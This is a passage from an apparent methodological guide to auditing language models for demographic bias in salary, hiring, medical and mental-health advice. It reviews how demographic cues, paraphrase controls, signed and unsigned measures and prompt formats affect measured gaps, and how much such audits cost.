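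Some profiles leave out a detail such as caste. GPT-4o's estimates for people with no stated caste were about the same as those for the General category, which covers the relatively advantaged castes. After advice, its estimates for Scheduled Castes, historically the most excluded groups, were 114,000 rupees lower than for General profiles. The model's default user was therefore relatively privileged. But every profile had a gender, so the data cannot show whether the default user was also a man.

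In another experiment, Mahajan added the person's district, and the gap in initial resources fell from 60.1% to 2.5%. She concludes that the model relies more on gender when it lacks geographic detail, but the drop may have come from removing older people. The main experiment covered 13 ages up to 70, and its median gap at age 25 was already zero. The district experiment used only one age, because its 777 districts, five education levels, three employment categories and two genders multiply to exactly its 23,310 prompts. Her tables give that age as 25. (The text attributes the fixed age to the caste experiment, but that experiment used all 13.) To find out what caused the drop, an auditor would have to compare 25-year-olds with and without a district.

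The district experiment shows that a model can make similar assumptions about men and women and still advise them differently. GPT-4o assumed nearly the same starting resources for both, but mentioned riskier assets in 43% of answers to men and 34% of answers to women. With so many prompts, chance is not a plausible explanation for this difference.

### Adding realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding detail about the employer increased bias, even though more detail leaves the model less to guess. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

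Four open models showed racial gaps of about two percentage points or less with simple prompts. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favored women. Removing Meta's statements about diversity made little difference.

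The effect depended on the combination of details. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to give reasons before answering, the gap under the Meta description disappeared. It returned when Karvonen and Marks told models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Realism may not be the whole explanation, because the simple prompts left less room for a gap between groups. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in the simple setting, compared with 40% to 83% in the realistic one. If a model accepts 95% of candidates overall from two equally large groups, the gap between the groups cannot exceed 10 points (100% versus 90%). Claude 4 Sonnet had the opposite problem and rejected nearly everyone under the top-10% rule, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that test.

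These were yes-or-no decisions, but the lesson also applies to advice. If Emily or Greg asked whether to negotiate a job offer, almost any adviser would say yes. An auditor is more likely to find a difference by asking what to do after the employer has called its offer final, because competent advisers would disagree about that.

### Checking two scenarios

The two invented scenarios below put these choices into practice.

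In a hiring scenario, the user might write, "I've been offered a marketing manager job in Chicago at $85,000. I have eight years of experience and a marketing degree, and I manage four people now. They say that's the top of their range. What should I write back?"

A mental health scenario might read, "My mother died three months ago and I still only sleep about four hours a night. I'm not in any danger, but I snapped at my boss yesterday. I get six free counseling sessions through work. Should I take time off or keep going?"

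| Check | Hiring | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Whose requests does it represent? | People with an offer in hand, not those still applying | Grieving employees with access to care, not people in crisis |
| Does it give the facts an adviser needs? | Yes; removing the experience would show what the model assumes | Mostly; removing the free sessions would show whether the model assumes some groups can pay for care |
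| Could good answers differ? | Yes: accept, push back or ask for other benefits | Yes: take leave, start counseling, see a doctor or adjust work |
| Does the text already suggest a group? | No | No, but details of the funeral might suggest a religion |
| Should the answer depend on the group? | Not the salary figure; the tone is disputed | Not how soon to seek help |
| What could a worse answer cost? | Lower pay now and smaller raises later | Delayed treatment, and possibly the job |
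| Would a real user write this? | Probably, though few would mention the degree | Probably, though many would leave out "I'm not in any danger" |

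## Signalling a person's group to the model

The job-offer scenario contains no information about who is asking, so the auditor has to add a demographic cue. Most audits use a single type of cue and treat the result as the model's response to the group. This is valid only if other cues for the same group would give the same result, and often they do not.

### Four types of cue

Tonneau and colleagues start with a user who has had unexplained weight loss for two days and asks whether to see a doctor. They signal that the user is Black in four ways:

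- First name: a line of stored memory before the question gives the user's name as Tyrone.
- Stated identity: the memory line describes the user as a Black male.
- Dialect: the question becomes "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days", in African American Vernacular English (AAVE).
- Earlier conversation: the question follows a real exchange in which a Black man asked a chatbot about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power.

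Each cue also signals something besides race. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between pairs of first names to fill a blank in a sentence. Gender influenced the choice most, followed by age, popularity and race. Names can also suggest religion. One list that Tonneau and colleagues used has the Jewish names Yitzchok and Tzipora among its White names, and Mamadou and Fatou, which are common in Muslim families in West Africa, among its Black names.

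Even the spelling of a name can matter. Models process text in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, note that Emily may be one token and Emilee two. Among fairly common names, 64.8% of those associated with White men were a single token in at least one of 12 tokenizers, compared with 12.1% of those associated with Black women. When they paired names of similar frequency associated with the same race and gender, single-token and split names still differed in how strongly models linked them to qualities such as competence. That difference may come from how often each name appeared in the training data, which they could not observe, rather than from the splitting.

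A stated identity, such as "I'm a woman", is the clearest cue but often an unnatural one. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model may take such a statement as a request for a tailored answer. A large effect might then show how the model responds to that apparent request rather than how it treats women who don't mention their gender.

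Dialect changes the wording of the request itself. Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to translate their questions into AAVE, and a native speaker checked every component. The translations kept all the numbers but replaced some place names with local nicknames, such as Chi-Town for Chicago, which also make the writer sound less formal in a question about a management job. Many Black Americans use standard English, so comparing the two versions mixes the effect of race with the effect of informality.

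An earlier conversation can signal a user's group, but its topic can also affect the model's advice. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) put advice questions after thousands of real conversations and found that topic predicted the answers better than the user's group did. Models suggested higher salaries after talk of luxury travel and lower ones after talk of budgets or job searches. Where suggested salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342, but changing the conversation could change the suggested salary by up to $20,000.

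Whether to remove the effect of topic depends on what the auditor wants to know. Younger users discuss job searches more often, which could lower the salaries suggested to them even if the model ignores age. An auditor who wants to know what advice young people receive should keep the difference in topics, while one testing whether the model reacts to age itself should compare younger and older users who discussed the same thing.

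### Building a list of names

Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, show how to build a list for experiments on people:

1. Find distinctive names: they looked for common first names whose bearers were at least 90% White, Hispanic or Asian, or at least 80% Black, and set separate thresholds for surnames.
2. Combine them: ten first names and ten surnames for each of four groups gave 400 full names. They added 200 that paired Asian surnames with English first names.
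3. Test them: 4,026 US residents gave more than 44,000 ratings of the race, income, education and citizenship that the names suggested.

Respondents identified the intended race 85% of the time for names from their own group and 71% of the time for names from other groups. They also expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes than people with White names, so perceived class could explain part of any gap in the model's advice.

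A list of names that signals race to people may not signal it to a model. When Tonneau and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it output "Black" for 35.6% of prompts with Black names from one published list, but for only 8.6% with names from another. The second list included Jackson, Naomi and Natasha. If an auditor found no racial gap with those names, the reason might be that the model rarely classified them as Black.

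Several names per group are needed because every name has associations of its own. With only Emily and Greg, an auditor cannot separate the effect of gender from whatever else distinguishes those two names. If these individual effects are independent, they alone would produce a gap between groups with a typical size (standard deviation) of:

s × √(2 ÷ n)

Here s is the typical size of one name's effect and n is the number of names per group. If s is $1,000, the result is about $1,400 with one name per group and $200 with 50. Sending Emily's prompt a thousand times would not help, because every answer would still reflect the associations of "Emily". But adding names doesn't remove an association that the whole list shares. If all the Black names suggest a low income, the auditor has to replace some of them or match the two lists on perceived income.

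*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) raises ethical and scientific objections to inferring identity from names, including cultural insensitivity. Some identities have no corresponding names. Weeber and colleagues tried to signal a non-binary user with names used by both men and women, then relabeled the group "unisex" because such a name doesn't show that anyone is non-binary.

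### Whether different cues give the same result

Tonneau and colleagues expanded 501 of Kearney and colleagues' medical, salary and legal questions into 14,440 by varying details such as symptoms, jobs and cities. They then added cues for Black and White men and women to make 14.8 million prompts, which they gave to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The cues included names from three lists and earlier conversations from two datasets.

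For each question, they calculated how far a cue moved the answer:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer with no cue

If a model recommends a doctor in 40% of answers with no cue and 50% with a Black-sounding name, the shift is 10 percentage points. Repeating this for every question gives a list of shifts for each cue. The researchers calculated the correlation between pairs of lists. A correlation of 1 means that the two cues' shifts rise and fall together across the questions, and 0 means that the shifts have no linear relationship.

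| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same race, different sets of earlier conversations | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same race, earlier conversation and other types of cue | 0.7 |
| Same race, dialect and other types of cue | 0.49 |
| Same race, all pairs of different cue types | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

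The central result is that the way the answers changed depended more on the type of cue than on the group it signaled. A Black name and a White name changed the answers in nearly the same way (0.98), while a Black name and a Black dialect often changed them differently (0.66). Much of the difference between Emily's answers and answers to an unsigned message could therefore come from adding any name at all, which is a reason to compare her answers with Greg's instead.

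Correlation measures whether the two groups' shifts follow the same pattern across questions and is unaffected by a constant gap between them, so a correlation of 0.98 does not show that a model treats the groups equally. If a model recommended that Greg ask for exactly $5,000 more than Emily on every question, the correlation between their shifts would be 1.

Chance probably explains part of the low figure for dialect. For each question, the name averages cover 100 Black names, so random variation mostly cancels out. There was only one AAVE version of each question, so its average rests on three answers from each open model and one from GPT-5.2. Noisy averages correlate less well even when the underlying effects are identical. This explanation does not work for earlier conversations, where each average covers 100 conversations with Black users.

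The direction of measured bias can depend on the cue used to signal a user's group. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue, model and type of advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, the results favored Black users with at least one cue and White users with another, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.02 depending on the cue. The direction also reversed in eight of nine combinations for gender.

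OLMo 2 suggested salaries about 8% lower when the question was written in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), or $6,800 less on an $85,000 offer. When a different cue signalled race, its suggestions were slightly higher for Black users. When the researchers asked OLMo 2 to guess the race of users writing in AAVE, it almost never answered "Black". A model's stated guess may not reveal everything that affects its answers, but the wording could have lowered the salaries without the model inferring race. Either way, Black users who write in AAVE would receive worse advice.

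An audit that used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Tonneau and colleagues describe this as getting the direction of the gap wrong, but their count also includes cases where only the single cue or only the majority showed a gap. In most comparisons, three of the seven or eight cues were lists of names that gave nearly identical results, which made name lists more likely to match the majority.

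The study's main limitation for open-ended advice is that every prompt demanded a yes, a no or a single number, so the results cannot show whether a dialect changes the tone of an answer or whether the model leaves out company shares. Weeber and colleagues included one open-ended task, with 166 requests for help writing about political issues, and found significant differences in only 3 of 18 combinations of cue and attribute. But they scored only the political stance of each text. Little is known about how far cues disagree in long career or mental-health advice.

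### How the prompt presents an identity

The same information can affect a model differently depending on where it appears. Weeber and colleagues tested seven models on 24 combinations of task and attribute. Stating the user's identity in the user's own message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of them. Putting a name in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, did so in only one. Real conversations produced differences in nine, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine. These figures count statistically significant results, so they don't show how large the differences were.

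Weeber and colleagues think the user's message had more influence than the system prompt because it came later, but they cite another study that found more bias with system prompts. Until researchers understand why the results differ, an auditor should put the cue wherever the product being tested would put it.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, studied how prompt wording affects open-ended text. They asked five models to write self-descriptions and social media biographies as members of 15 groups. They assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), asked the model to think of such a person, or introduced the identity through interview questions and answers. In some prompts, they replaced the explicit description with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez".

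The researchers counted words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black women. Signalling the group with surnames produced fewer of these words, as did using an interview format. Choosing between "You are" and "Think of" made little difference. Phrasing could also change the language of the answer. When English prompts asked Gemma 3 27B to think of a person explicitly described as Hispanic, about 70% of its self-descriptions were not in English, compared with none when the prompts used surnames.

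Writing as a Hispanic woman is a different task from advising one, so these results don't show how large any effect on advice would be. They do show that an auditor should try several ways of phrasing an identity before attributing a result to it. Surnames can also signal the wrong group. Models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, for example by describing a Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

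### Age, disability and intersecting groups

The measured effect of a user's age can depend heavily on the cue. When prompts stated that a user was older, the models in Weeber and colleagues' study suggested salaries up to $5,000 higher and recommended medical attention more often. Kearney and colleagues used real conversations and found instead that models suggested lower salaries to older users and recommended seeing a doctor less often. Both teams drew on the same set of questions but tested different models, so the cue may not be the only reason their results differ. The salary questions already stated the person's experience, which removes the most obvious justification for using age.

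Disability is harder to signal because no first name or dialect corresponds to it. The user has to mention it or something related, such as a screen reader. That can change which advice is good, since a candidate who needs special equipment may want to discuss it before accepting an offer. An auditor can reduce this problem by asking about something the disability doesn't affect, such as the salary figure. Mentioning a disability can also affect assumptions about other attributes. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were especially likely to associate a neutral question with a particular race or gender when the user mentioned a disability.

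People belong to several groups at once, and the effects may not simply add up. Suppose a model tells White men to ask for $95,000, White women $94,000, Black men $94,000 and Black women $89,000. The gender gap is $1,000 for White users and $5,000 for Black users. The difference between those gaps is the interaction:

interaction = (Black men − Black women) − (White men − White women) = $5,000 − $1,000 = $4,000

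An audit that used only the names Emily and Greg would report a gap of $1,000 and miss most of the harm. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that the 42-template audit by Salinas, Haim and Nyarko found the least advantageous advice for Black women. An audit that varies one attribute at a time cannot detect such a pattern. Weeber and colleagues used this design because testing every combination would have required too much computation. Lutz and colleagues crossed five racial or ethnic groups with three genders, and found that descriptions of non-binary personas had the most group-specific words and the least variety.

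### Several cues for one job offer

To test for both racial and gender bias, an auditor could take the request about the $85,000 marketing job in Chicago and signal four groups: Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

| Cue | Versions of the request | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| First name | 20 names per group, including Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal | Match the groups on the age and income that the names suggest |
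| Stated identity | 5 phrasings per group, such as "I'm a Black woman" | Use the same phrasings for every group |
| Dialect | 5 versions in AAVE and 5 in casual standard English | Keep "Chicago" and all figures unchanged; ask native speakers to check the wording |
| Earlier conversation | 20 real conversations per group | Match topic and length across groups |

Adding one version with no cue brings the total to 191 prompts before resampling. The dialect versions test only race, because AAVE does not indicate gender. Comparing them with casual standard English helps separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

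In separate sessions, the auditor should ask the model to guess which group each prompt signals. If the model cannot infer the group from a set of names, finding no gap with those names is weak evidence that it would treat the groups alike in other conversations.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue separately, along with the range, rather than a single combined figure. Suppose the model suggests $3,000 less to women than to men when it sees a name, $4,000 less when the user states their gender, and $1,000 more when the cue is an earlier conversation. The average is $2,000 less, which hides the fact that the third cue favours women. If the chatbot stores its users' names, the $3,000 gap is the most relevant to Emily, who signed her message but never mentioned her gender.

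## Separating a demographic effect from ordinary sensitivity to wording

Suppose an auditor changes only the signature on the job-offer request from Greg to Emily, and the answers differ by more than resampling can explain. The name change caused the difference, but gender may not be the reason. Language models also react to small edits that don't change the meaning, so the advice might have changed just as much if Greg had written "the top of the range" instead of "the top of their range". Before attributing the difference to gender, the auditor has to know how much an ordinary edit changes the answer.

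### Why one edit changes several things

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call each counterfactual edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that bundles several changes. Replacing "he" with "she" in a patient's history changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the words in the model's input and how they relate to the rest of the text. Writing "female patient" would signal the same gender but change the text in different ways. There is therefore no single effect of gender that an auditor could measure separately from the words that express it.

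Careless editing adds further differences. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, checked DiscrimEval, a 2023 benchmark of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. A language model had written its prompts, and 91% of the sets meant to differ only in race also differed in other ways. Descriptions of 60-year-old military recruits ranged from "young" to "elderly", depending on race and gender. A model that turned down one of these recruits might have been responding to the word "elderly". Christian and Mazor instead used templates, which remove accidental differences but cannot separate gender from the words that signal it.

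### Three controls

Yang and colleagues compare each demographic edit with changes that should not matter. They use three controls:

- Matched paraphrase: they measure the share of tokens that the demographic edit changes, then have GPT-5.2 reword about the same share of the original prompt without changing its meaning. To match a gender swap that altered one token out of 58, GPT-5.2 turned "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache".
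- Fixed sentence: they put an irrelevant sentence at the start of the prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."
- Resampling: they collect ten answers to the unchanged prompt.

The amount of rewording can affect how often a model's answers change. When Yang and colleagues increased it from 5% to 60% of the tokens in a set of medical cases, the share of answers that changed on one question rose from 6% to 14%. Almost any model would therefore look unbiased if an auditor compared the effect of a one-word gender swap with that of a complete neutral rewrite, and biased if the auditor compared the effect of dialect with that of one added neutral sentence.

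For each case, they calculate how much more the answer changes after the demographic edit than after the paraphrase:

extra change = d(original, swapped) − d(original, paraphrased)

Here d is the distance between the model's answers to two versions of a prompt. For questions with a fixed set of answers, Yang and colleagues can calculate d from the probability that the model gives each answer, which reveals shifts too small to change the answer. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 70% for the original prompt, 60% after a gender swap and 62% after a paraphrase. If d is the difference in probability, it is 10 percentage points for the gender swap and 8 for the paraphrase, so the extra change is 2 points. A paired t-test then checks whether the average extra change over all cases is greater than zero.

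A test this strict might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues tried it on an obvious one. They swapped the patient's gender and asked two Llama 3.1 models, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model's answer changed in 87% of cases and the larger model's in 96%, and the test easily detected both effects.

### Earlier findings against these controls

Yang and colleagues used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a matched paraphrase. That is about 137 questions compared with 130, a difference chance could easily produce. Without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% could be mistaken for serious gender bias.

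A larger DeepSeek-R1 model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). It changed its answers half as often as the smaller model, but only the larger model showed a detectable gender effect. Because the test compares the gender swap with other edits, an erratic model can pass more easily than a stable one, so an auditor should report both rates as well as the difference between them.

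The researchers then returned to MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient cases, each with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. Its creators had reported that models were more sensitive than clinicians to a patient's gender and writing style. Yang and colleagues tested four edits on two Llama models: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound uncertain and making the language more colorful. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of edit, model, question and five measures of change. After correction for the number of tests, only five showed significantly more change than the matched paraphrase. All five involved colorful language and the smaller model, and none of the 60 gender tests was significant.

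This is only limited evidence of equal treatment. A test with 100 cases could miss a small gender effect. On one question, the smaller model answered yes in 99 of the 100 original cases, which made changed answers hard to detect. The five measures also describe the same answers in different ways, so the 120 tests are equivalent to far fewer independent checks.

When tested against resampling alone, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed the answers by more than chance, including two of the gender swaps on the larger model. Twelve of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase control. The two comparisons used different statistics, so part of the drop from 14 to two may have come from the change of test. Even so, an auditor who only resamples could easily mistake a reaction to wording for a reaction to gender.

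### Pain treatment and the limits of the paraphrase test

Q-Pain is a set of medical cases for testing whether a model denies pain treatment to some groups more often than others. Yang and colleagues repeated its original experiment on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model. They compared eight race-and-gender groups in pairs and found significant differences in five of the 28 pairs. In three of those five, the model was more likely to deny treatment to Asian men. Paraphrasing also produced a significant shift in four of the five, and they concluded that the apparent racial bias may largely reflect general sensitivity to the prompt.

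That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A significant paraphrase effect shows that GPT-2 reacts to rewording, but it does not explain why Asian men repeatedly did worse. In a separate analysis of male patients, Yang and colleagues measured the log-odds of treatment (the logarithm of the odds that the model recommends it) relative to each control applied to a White patient's case:

| Control | Asian patients | Black patients | Difference |
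|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | −0.087 | +0.034 | −0.121 |
| Matched paraphrase | −0.004 | +0.117 | −0.121 |

The result for Asian patients was significant when the control was the fixed sentence but not when it was the paraphrase. The figure for Asian patients was 0.121 below the figure for Black patients with either control, because changing the control moved both by the same amount.

Newer models do better on these cases. Yang and colleagues found no significant racial disadvantage in two Qwen3 models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports tests of 17 models on 50 Q-Pain cases and six others. The tests compared answers to the same case with the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices as far as the software allows. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing across the models.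 For 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases, the data ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale. This is more informative than a non-significant result alone because it limits how large any remaining difference could be.

### A small change that always favors one group

The tests described so far mostly measure unsigned change, meaning how far an answer moves regardless of direction. They can miss bias against a group, which is a signed change.

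Suppose an auditor has 100 versions of the job-offer request. Rewording a request moves the recommended salary by $3,000, up half the time and down the other half. Changing Greg to Emily lowers it by $1,000 every time. Rewording moves the figure three times as far, so the unsigned test shows no effect of gender beyond that of rewording. But the effects of rewording average out to zero, while women are always told to ask for $1,000 less than men.

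In practice, changing the name would probably also cause some random variation. Suppose it lowers the salary by $1,000 and, like any other edit, also moves it up or down by $3,000. Half of the women then get a figure $4,000 lower than the men, and the other half get one $2,000 higher. The average unsigned change is ($4,000 + $2,000) ÷ 2 = $3,000, the same as for rewording, but the average signed change is still −$1,000. One group could therefore be at a consistent disadvantage even when two rates of changed answers are nearly equal, such as 14.9% and 14.1%.

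Yang and colleagues found a real effect of this kind in occupation classification. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, half of them about women, and asked for each person's profession. Using gender swaps in both directions, they estimated that changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. A shift of that size would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38% if a model were undecided. But counting changed answers would have made the bias look negligible, because the models were nearly certain about most biographies and the gender swap changed the answer only about 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

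In the reanalysis of DiscrimEval, describing a person as Black instead of White raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a favorable decision by an average of 1.00. None of the benchmark's 14 demographic comparisons showed a significantly larger change than the matched paraphrase, but these tests were all unsigned. Because they ignored the direction of each change, they could have missed a consistent advantage for one group.

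Christian and Mazor rewrote 65 of the same scenarios as strict templates and used a signed test on them. They found that race and gender systematically affected the decisions of both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. Both models favored Black people, and Qwen also favored women. Yang and colleagues tested different models, so the results don't conflict. The signed test didn't need a paraphrase control to rule out a general reaction to extra words, because every group's prompt used the same template and such a reaction would have affected all groups alike.

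A signed average still cannot separate the effect of gender from the effects of other associations with the name Emily. Paraphrasing Greg's message won't reveal those effects either, because the paraphrase never contains the name Emily. Auditors therefore need to test many names and several types of cue.

Unsigned change is still useful because it captures effects that cancel out across cases. A model that raised Emily's salary by $10,000 in half of all cases and lowered it by $10,000 in the rest would favor neither gender on average, but it would give many women bad advice because of their gender. Auditors should therefore report both signed and unsigned change.

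### Extending the controls to long answers

Yang and colleagues' most sensitive measures need the probability of each possible answer, which is impractical for a page of negotiation advice. An auditor can instead measure the distance between the texts themselves:

extra distance = D(Greg, Emily) − D(Greg, Greg reworded)

D is the average distance between an answer to one prompt and an answer to the other, over many sampled answers. The choice of distance measure is a separate problem. Suppose the average distance is 0.25 between two answers to Greg's original prompt, 0.28 between an answer to that prompt and one to its reworded version, and 0.30 between an answer to Greg's original prompt and one to Emily's. The name adds 0.05 to the distance that chance alone produces, but only 0.02 to the distance that rewording produces. The auditor would repeat this for every scenario and test whether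 the average extra distance exceeds zero.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) developed part of this method in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" should have nearly the same embedding. As in the FiSCo method, they then check whether answers to the two prompts are less alike than answers to the same prompt. To test the difference, they repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two prompts and count how often shuffling produces a difference at least as large as the original one.

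One experiment put an instruction such as "Act as a comedian" before a health question. GPT-4's answers changed significantly when it was told to act as a comedian, but not when it was told to act as a doctor. The test compares answers to the edited prompt only with repeated answers to the original prompt, so a significant result could still be a reaction to wording. The results also depended on the choice of embedding.

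Neither team combined a matched paraphrase, a demographic cue and long advice, so several problems remain untested. Matching the share of tokens works for short answers, but none of these studies shows that it is the right match for a page of text. Models often repeat a user's phrasing, so answers to a reworded prompt could differ more in wording than in advice, which could hide an effect of gender. Small rewordings can also change the task. Changing "What should I write back?" to "How should I respond?", for example, invites a strategy instead of a draft email. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a real demographic effect is harder to detect when the paraphrase changes the meaning.

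Edits that change much of the text are especially hard to match with a paraphrase. In the MedPerturb experiments, nearly all the paraphrases for small edits came within half a percentage point of the target. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came that close, and the rest changed too few tokens. An auditor who translates Emily's request into a dialect would have the same problem.

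A distance measures how much two answers differ but not in which direction, so the auditor still needs a directional score, such as the salary figure or how firmly the answer recommends negotiating.

### Varying the whole prompt

A paraphrase changes a few words, but auditors also choose the question format, the instructions and the order of the options. In *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024) gave 12 models of an earlier generation multiple-choice questions about gender stereotypes in nine formats, which differed only in the task instruction and in whether the option letters were capitals. On a bias scale from −100 to 100, one version of Llama 2 scored 34 points higher in one format than in another. Adding four solved examples to the prompt reduced the range to about 8 points. The ranking of the models also changed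 with the format.

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale with eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each model whether it agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, wording the question in five equivalent ways, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 pairs of model and statement.

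Some of those changes were due to chance. On a smaller set of 320 combinations, Gan and colleagues compared three different wordings with three identical requests, so the answer had the same number of chances to change in each case. It changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and 6.3% with identical ones, even though the researchers had set the models to minimize randomness. Wording therefore added about 4 percentage points. The uncertainty range included zero when the researchers accounted for having tested only eight models, so the effect may not hold for models in general.

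Changing the type of task affected comparisons between models more clearly. Gan and colleagues presented the same statements in four task formats, which included answering a question about a short story and choosing the more natural of two sentences. In 9 of the 28 pairs of models, the model that looked less biased in one format looked more biased in another. The reversal was statistically clear in 5 of those pairs.

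They also tested how best to divide a fixed number of requests among prompts. Their reference score for each model was its average over 360 prompt templates, which varied the task, the role assigned to the model, the tone and the viewpoint. An audit that used all 200 requests on one template missed the reference by 10.63 percentage points on average. Spreading the requests at random over all the templates and statements cut the error to 1.86 points, and dividing them evenly among 18 types of prompt cut it only slightly further, to 1.75. A broad sample was bound to come closer to the reference, because the reference is an average over the same templates. This mix of templates does not represent what real users write, so an auditor should spread requests over plausible user prompts instead of copying it.

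Forced choices were also a poor guide to free text. When Gan and colleagues required both a choice and an explanation, in 31.2% of answers the choice matched a stereotype that the explanation did not endorse. The reverse happened in only 3.0%.

These scores measure how often a model endorses stereotypes, not how differently it advises two users. If a new instruction lowers the salaries a model recommends to Emily and Greg by $5,000 each, the gap between them stays the same. Prompt format affects the measured bias only if it changes the answers for one group more than for the other.

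There is some evidence that the format of a question can change which group a model favors. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) tests decisions about charitable aid in which models rate, rank or divide money among applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran report that models in this benchmark favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. They did not find the same reversal in hiring, lending or medical triage, and rewording the instructions did not change the racial gap in hiring scores. Models did rank candidates slightly higher when they were listed first, by 0.11 positions on average. Reversing the order of two job candidates might therefore change a chatbot's answer, so an auditor should test both orders equally often.

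Auditors can check a signed result in the same way. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measures how often a description of a person shifts a model's decision in that person's favor, minus how often it shifts the decision against them. The paper reports rerunning this test on six models with three new wordings and 20 dilemmas, and concludes that the original phrasing did not explain the imbalance.

Who is asking can affect the advice more than the demographic group under test. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, asked four versions of ChatGPT what opening salary offer to make. All four gave significantly different figures depending on the new hire's gender, but the figures differed more depending on whether the employee or the employer was asking. An audit that included a larger share of employee requests for one gender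 than the other could therefore produce a large false gender gap.

### A grid of controls and its cost

For the job-offer request, an auditor could combine these controls in 20 prompts per scenario:

| Version of the request | Prompts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original, signed Greg or Emily | 2 | Measure the gap |
| Two matched paraphrases, with each name | 4 | Measure the effect of rewording |
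| Irrelevant opening sentence, with each name | 2 | Check the result without relying on paraphrases |
| Original, with a second man's and a second woman's name | 2 | Measure the effect of a new name when gender stays the same |
| Four different formats, such as a request for a draft email or a list of options, with each name | 8 | Check whether the gap depends on the format |
| Experience cut from eight years to two, with each name | 2 | Check that the audit can detect a change that should affect the advice |

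The second pair of names is an especially close control for a change of signature, because replacing Greg with Brad is the same kind of edit as replacing Greg with Emily but doesn't change the implied gender. An auditor who picks new names for each scenario can cover many names without extra requests.

The change in experience tests whether the audit works at all. Vohra and Ravikiran ran a similar test by adding artificial disparities of known size to their data. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. An auditor who finds no gap between Emily and Greg should state the smallest gap the audit could have detected.

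With 50 scenarios and 10 answers to each prompt, the grid takes 20 × 50 × 10 = 10,000 model calls. The repeated answers also serve as the resampling control. Geiger and colleagues paid $107.60 for 395,200 calls in June 2024, or about 27 cents per 1,000, but each answer was a single salary figure. If an answer averages 800 tokens and the model costs $10 per million output tokens, 10,000 answers would cost about $80, not counting the prompts and scoring.

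An auditor limited to 2,000 calls could collect two answers to each prompt instead of ten. Gan and colleagues' results suggest that this is better than keeping ten answers and dropping most of the prompt versions, although they measured errors in an overall score, not in the gap between groups.

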